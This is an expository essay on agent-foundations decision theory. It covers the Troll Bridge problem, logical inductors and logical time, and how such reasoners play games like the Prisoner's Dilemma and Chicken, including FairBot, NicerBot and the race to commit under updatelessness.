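Christiano's wealthy trader fails if the market responds fully to proofs, but probably succeeds if the market responds a little less. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, abramdemski calls this kind of solution "worryingly unprincipled". Making prices follow proofs more closely makes the agent's decisions much worse, even though it should be an improvement because it removes an opportunity for exploitation. Diffractor also calls the construction a hack and expects the true solution to do without exploration steps.

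### Versions without an early stage

*Troll Bridge* (2019), a fuller account by abramdemski, again credits the results to Eisenstat and shows that the failure isn't limited to policy selection or even to logical inductors. In the purely logical version of the problem, the agent acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge survives and −10 if it blows up, and staying is worth 0.

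The agent reasons that if it had a proof that crossing yields −10 and crossed anyway, it must also have proved that crossing yields something else. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. Staying put is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. But it should be uncertain whether the bridge would blow up. Instead it is sure that it would, reasoning as though its decision to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent.

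In the probabilistic version, the decision itself looks wrong. The agent gives probability 0 to anything refutable. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and otherwise compares expected payoffs. The first condition, known as the chicken rule, keeps the agent from being certain that it won't take an action. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The same argument makes the agent certain that crossing would cause an explosion, however unlikely it considered one beforehand. Suppose the payoff is -0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing. Crossing would then be worthwhile if the chance of success were above about one in ten million, but the agent still refuses.

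According to the essay, which omits the proof for this case, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, reliably collecting 10, until it finds the argument and stops crossing.

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and only an inconsistent reasoner could prove that. abramdemski replied by comparing the problem to chess, in which a player should work out where a move leads before calling it foolish. If the player instead assumes that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would then play the rest of the game badly, the move looks bad only because the player avoids it.

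*Troll Bridge* calls its problem "the real smoking lesion". A hidden fault, here inconsistent axioms, would lead to both the action and the bad outcome. The agent avoids the action because it treats the action as evidence of the fault. The tickle defence would require the agent to settle whether its axioms are consistent before it acts, but a consistent agent can't prove that they are.

### Whether the test is fair

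*Musings on Exploration* considers Troll Bridge an unfair test, because a troll could target almost any method of learning. If an agent explores when it expects to learn something valuable, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that expected value is high. A person might fail too, if the troll responded to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". The essay argues that an agent must experiment with its own actions to learn about causes, so no one should expect good results in an environment that punishes such experiments.

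This is a good excuse for the pessimistic agent, which can't find out that ordinary crossing is safe. It is a weaker excuse for an agent that already crosses for good reasons and then reasons its way to not crossing. *Troll Bridge* points out that an initially optimistic learner that uses no logical reasoning keeps crossing.

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that Löb's theorem no longer holds if "has a probability of at least 0.95" replaces "is provable". This is because ψ may have a probability of only 0.90 even if φ and "if φ, then ψ" each have a probability of 0.95. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't stop probabilistic reasoners from trusting themselves. But the troll argument is about actual proofs, so it still applies to an agent that uses probabilities if the agent treats proved sentences as certain.

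An agent that acts on proofs can't simply give up exploration and the chicken rule either, because it would again be open to spurious counterfactuals. *Troll Bridge* adds that its problem was originally a counterexample to proof-length counterfactuals, which generalise the chicken rule. The problem is therefore awkward for the toy model of logical time, in which a reasoner can safely suppose a provable sentence false as long as its proof is out of reach.

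### Keeping counterfactuals and conditionals apart

The 2021 essay suggests another way to get the agent across the bridge. The agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones in every situation that actually arises, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose both kinds of expectation put crossing at 10 and staying at 0. In the hypothetical case where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10. The counterfactual expectation can remain at 10, so the agent crosses because crossing looks best, and the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. The proof that crossing leads to an explosion therefore fails, and the two expectations stay equal in reality.

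A troll could instead punish anyone whose two expectations differed in that hypothetical case. abramdemski answers that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditioning, while those who do would refuse to cross. Nobody could then get the reward, so there would be no mistake to explain.

The hard part is making the two expectations agree without a rule that forces them to. In an ordinary inductor, a proof of "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" makes a share in "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" worthless, which drives the conditional price to zero. One idea is a new kind of conditional bet, a separate contract that would pay out if the agent crosses and the bridge holds, and refund the stake if the agent doesn't cross. Traders could price it by how earlier crossings turned out, whatever the proofs implied. This would abandon the usual definition of conditional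 probability as a ratio. The essay doesn't construct such a market, and its proposals aren't updateless, so an agent that used one of them would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

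## Several reasoners at different stages

The troll only reacts to the agent. If the other party also forms beliefs and makes choices, each may try to predict the other, and it is less clear which comes first in logical time. The easiest case is when both use the same inductor and one runs it for longer.

### One inductor, two running times

Suppose an early agent acts on the prices at stage 1,000 and a late agent acts on the same inductor's prices at stage 1,000,000. The inductor passes through stage 1,000 before it reaches stage 1,000,000, so the late agent can look up everything the early agent believed. The early agent can't look up the late agent's prices, but it may still be able to predict what the late agent does. abramdemski points out that agents based on logical inductors can predict each other from what similar agents do in similar situations. Once an agent behaves in a reliable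 pattern, inductors at fairly early stages can learn it, even if the agent has far more computing power than they do.

This is almost a loop, because the late agent can respond to a forecast that already anticipates its response. abramdemski thinks traditional game theory relies on complete loops. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, as if every player chose after all the rest. Between stages, a forecast made without running the late agent's whole calculation can be wrong, so the late agent always adds a little information. If the early price of "the late agent cooperates" is 0.98 and that price is well calibrated, learning the actual choice provides about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with a full bit at a price of 0.5.

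How useful the forecast is depends on the late agent's rule. Suppose the late agent cooperates exactly when the stage-1,000 price of "the late agent cooperates" is below 1/2. That is another sentence about its own price, so the price stays close to 1/2 and the forecast is useless. A later stage can always read an earlier one, but an earlier stage can predict a later agent only if that agent behaves predictably.

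Breaking the loop this way has a cost, because the late agent can then treat the forecast as given, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

### Two inductors without a common clock

One inductor's prices may be much more accurate than another's at the same stage number. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs such a pair from any inductor P over Peano arithmetic, using sentences φ_n equivalent to "P's price for φ_n at stage n is below 1/2". P's price for φ_n at stage n approaches 1/2 as n grows. Running P is enough to determine whether φ_n is true, so the paper builds a second inductor from traders with enough time to run P. Its stage-n price for φ_n approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

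The two reasoners are both logical inductors over the same deductive process, but at every late enough stage n, one has settled φ_n and the other is almost completely unsure about it. Averaging their prices doesn't give them shared beliefs that meet the logical induction criterion. The average approaches 3/4 for the true sentences and 1/4 for the false ones, so a trader who buys when the price is near 3/4 and sells when it is near 1/4 gains about 25 cents each time.

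Stage numbers can differ even when the prices are the same. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* describes a sparse inductor that keeps only stages 2^(2^n) of an ordinary one, so its stage 5 is the ordinary inductor's stage 4,294,967,296.

We therefore need a further convention to say that one inductor's stage comes before another's. We could match the stages at which the two inductors settle the same fact, but different facts can give conflicting matches. Suppose inductor A settles X at stage 100 and Y at stage 200, while inductor B settles Y at stage 50 and X at stage 80. Matching by X pairs A's stage 100 with B's stage 80, but matching by Y pairs a later stage of A, 200, with an earlier stage of B, 50.

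Another convention would count A's stage as earlier than B's if B has time to compute A's prices at that stage. This never produces conflicting orders, but it leaves many pairs unordered. Two inductors of similar power may be unable to run each other, and their interactions often matter most. Demski's more recent work on when one inductor should trust another also concerns reasoners that need not share a clock.

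In a comment on the chess post by abramdemski, dranorter explains why agents might want a common convention. Suppose the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker has just noticed that the traveller is lying. Repeating the promise won't help, because the traveller is still the person who lied a moment ago. The traveller has to show that some logical time has passed, meaning that they have considered an earlier version of themselves who lied and was left in the desert, and have learned from it. They must also show that they won't change their mind during the drive, when they will have more time to think.

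If the two shared a notion of logical time, this would be like proving that one remembers a past event, perhaps by mentioning a detail or giving an agreed signal. But dranorter points out that they may be unable to imagine the same series of earlier encounters, or may have no incentive to. In this case both gain from a shared order, since the traveller gets a lift and the driver gets paid. When each would rather move first, they have a reason to disagree about the order.

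### Every game as a repeated game

According to abramdemski, all games are iterated games in logical time. An agent makes predictions about a decision problem by looking at similar problems that are small enough to examine, so the agent is later in logical time than those problems. They include the same game played by agents who have had less time to think. For an agent at stage 1,000,000, the game between the stage-1,000 agents is like an earlier round.

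An agent can treat a game that happens only once as the latest round of a repeated game. The earlier rounds are versions of the game in which the players reason less. This lets the agent use strategies for repeated games, such as tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two agents who use tit-for-tat this way can cooperate in a single game.

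Repetition allows too many outcomes. The folk theorem of game theory is, roughly, that almost any outcome of a repeated game can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than that player could secure alone. A player can secure 1 by always defecting, given the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier. Suppose both players cooperate 60% of the time, and only the first defects in the other 40%. The first averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second accepts this if the first threatens to defect forever otherwise. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

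The theorem doesn't say which equilibrium the players will reach. A player's moves also teach the other player what to expect, and abramdemski, citing Yoav Shoham and colleagues, says it is hard to separate this teaching from learning. The players can't avoid these problems by repeating the repeated game and learning which strategy works best, because that only makes a longer repeated game.

A commenter suggested learning how to play a single game from many rounds without letting strategies refer to particular past rounds. abramdemski replied that a learning method could still use the past strategically. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, it could keep going straight to see whether the other driver learns to swerve. dranorter saw some merit in the suggestion, because there are ways to "stay in the logical past", such as calculating an opponent's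 exact behaviour but refusing to look at parts of the result. But if memory can be limited in a different way at every step, games and rounds are no longer well defined.

### What logical-induction agents learn to play

abramdemski reports that agents that choose actions by their inductor's expected payoffs more or less converge to correlated equilibria with each other. These agents don't use tit-for-tat. A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator who picks a combination of moves at random, from known probabilities, and privately tells each player their own move. The players are in equilibrium if none of them can expect to gain by departing from the recommended move, given what it reveals about the other players' moves.

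*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts a 1997 proof about players with well-calibrated forecasts. The argument has four main steps:

1. Group the rounds in which a player's inductor gives nearly the same forecast of everyone's moves.
2. Within each group that keeps recurring, the actual frequencies match the forecast, because logical inductors are well calibrated.
3. Apart from rare exploration, the player takes an action only when it is a best reply to the forecast.
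4. An action that is a best reply to several forecasts is also a best reply to their average. So over all the rounds in which the player took that action, it was a best reply to what the others actually did.

If this holds for every player and action, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proves the same kind of result for much simpler learners, who switch actions with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having played the alternatives.

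For inductors, the proof assumes that a player's own move carries no information about the others' moves. This can fail if one inductor is much stronger. Suppose a weak inductor earns 1 if two coins differ, 0.01 if both show heads and 0 if both show tails, while a strong opponent wants them to match. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise at close to even odds, and the weak inductor would earn about 0.50. But the opponent can predict all of the weak inductor's moves except its rare exploration, so the weak inductor settles for heads and earns 0.01. (The figure of 0.01 is invented, but the game is from the source.) A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in any interesting case, such as perfectly symmetrical players.

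The result is bad news where it applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. A player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting. abramdemski finds it paradoxical that the agents learn from all the similar games within logic, yet each does worse even in its own decision because it cares only about that decision's payoff.

In Chicken, chance events early on can decide which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose each player gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives an example in which a wealthy trader in inductor A makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and a wealthy trader in inductor B does the same on odd-numbered days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. This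 pattern probably survives after the traders run out of money, because a player who explores by going straight on one of the other's days crashes.

With these payoffs, each player earns an average of 2 by alternating, compared with 1.5 if both randomised at the single-game equilibrium. The source doesn't prove that inductors would learn to alternate, but the example shows how a shared clock could help them, since they couldn't take turns without numbering the days in the same way.

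Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for their auction-based agents. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than that player can guarantee with a single fixed action, some pair of these agents will converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. They can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each aims only at its reward in the current round. If one agent tests the hypothesis that defecting yields 3 in a round when the other also defects, the reward is only 1, and the hypothesis loses credit. Cooperation can persist if the agents' tests keep coinciding, but the criterion doesn't require them to, so this theorem also doesn't determine which outcome a given pair will reach.

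### Cooperating slightly more than expected

Agents that act on proofs can cooperate more directly. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends this result to programs with limited computing resources, which can then do better than any correlated equilibrium. Earlier schemes had programs check whether they were identical, so a trivial difference in code could prevent cooperation.

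Agents that predict each other don't automatically cooperate. If two agents each cooperate with exactly the probability they expect from the other, any probability is self-consistent, including zero. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which cooperates with the probability it expects from the other player plus a small ε, capped at 1. If one NicerBot cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, then p = min(1, q + ε) and q = min(1, p + ε), and the only solution is p = q = 1. If ε is 0.01 and each player forecasts from the other's previous round, they go from never cooperating to always cooperating in 100 rounds. With the same ε, NicerBot cooperates 1% of the time against an opponent who always defects.

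NicerBot is not a best response to itself. Against a NicerBot that forecasts accurately, cooperating 99% of the time is enough to make it cooperate every time. This earns 2.01 on average with the payoffs above, while always cooperating earns 2. If the forecast were fixed at full cooperation, defecting would earn 3. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also says there is no obvious way to extend the rule to cleverer strategies, such as one that cooperates with FairBot but exploits opponents who cooperate unconditionally.

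The same source proposes instead that each player receive a chain of predictions about what the other will do, what the other predicts the player will do, and so on. To calculate the result, one player moves with no prediction, the other moves after receiving a prediction of that move, and the process continues indefinitely. The moves then form an ordered sequence instead of a loop. A probabilistic FairBot that copies the first prediction, and cooperates if it has none, always cooperates with itself.

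A commenter objected that real agents would have to produce these predictions themselves and rule out opponents who behave well in every finite chain but defect in the infinite one. That would require proofs about each other's programs, and agents who could find such proofs might as well use them to cooperate directly. The scheme isn't built on logical inductors, and its source leaves the connection to them as an open problem.

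### The race to decide early

Two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time. abramdemski warns that being later isn't always an advantage. For example, suppose A and B play Chicken using the same inductor, with A choosing its policy at stage 100 and B at stage 50. By stage 100, A can see that B has committed to going straight, so A swerves and gets 1 while B gets 3. A would have done better to choose at stage 40, but then B would want to choose at stage 30. The agents end up choosing at early stages, where the inductor's prices have no guarantee of quality.

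In 2019 abramdemski raised this as an objection to updateless decision theory in general. An updateless agent does well against agents who only respond to what they see, because it can fix its policy first and leave them to adapt. But when two updateless agents meet, each tries to commit before the other while also trying to understand how the other will react. A policy is harder to choose than a single action, and the race to commit leaves less time to choose it.

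The option to wait doesn't remove the problem, because choosing when to decide can be another game of Chicken with the same payoffs. Suppose that two agents who both wait will both swerve, and that an agent who waits will swerve if the other has committed to going straight. If q is the early price of "the other agent waits", committing is worth 3q and waiting is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so committing is better whenever q is above 1/2. If both early prices are 0.6, each agent values committing at 1.8 and waiting at 1.6, so both commit and both get 0.

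An agent at an early stage can coordinate with its later versions because they all start from the same beliefs. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues also concern versions of one agent with a single prior. Two separate agents don't share starting beliefs, and if they go back to an earlier stage, they lose what they have learned about each other from experience. abramdemski suggested that agents might instead learn when to be updateless, but was unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

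### Learning or commitment

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the conflict is fundamental. Learning helps an agent respond to its situation, but letting an action depend on what it learns can give others power over that action. In Chicken, an agent that goes straight only if it sees the other player swerve can be made to swerve. Even just by thinking about the other player's incentives, the agent may learn that the other is likely to go straight, and may regret learning it.

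Soto argues that letting the agent learn everything and then decide which information to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still ignoring information. The agent can avoid this when it knows exactly where a fact will be useful. For example, if only a quiz host will ever ask for the parity of a distant digit of pi, the agent can commit to computing it for the quiz and using it nowhere else. But an agent usually can't list such occasions in advance. Soto and Demski's framework, built on logical inductors, left open which information to act on, much as policy selection leaves f open.

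Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but adds that the past self has to choose those responses using its early beliefs. Agents with different early beliefs may choose incompatible policies. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to coordinate anyway. Soto is less confident, because greater ability also helps each agent find ways to take a larger share. Similarly, getting better at Go makes it easier for a player to beat a human, but not a copy of itself.

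Another commenter questioned whether anyone can decide "first", since each agent only discovers what its program was always going to output. The outputs are fixed, but the agents don't know them while they are still calculating. For Soto, going first in logical time means settling on an action after less thought, so that the other agent can take that action into account.

One proposal would end the race by having agents learn from every computation and be updateless only about observations of the world. Such an agent always uses its latest mathematical beliefs, so it has no early selection stage to compete over. It gives up the gains from counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, a loss that the commenter who proposed the idea was willing to accept. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. Even if there were, agents who followed the rule could still meet others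 who didn't and gained by committing early.

Another suggestion was to make early commitment unprofitable. If B has committed to going straight, A could also go straight 40% of the time. B would then average 1.8, less than the 2 it would get if both swerved. A would average 0.6, though it could get 1 by always swerving. Soto asks why A should accept that loss once it knows B's commitment, and why B couldn't have committed even earlier to punishing agents who respond this way. Whether the threat works depends on what B believed about A when B committed.
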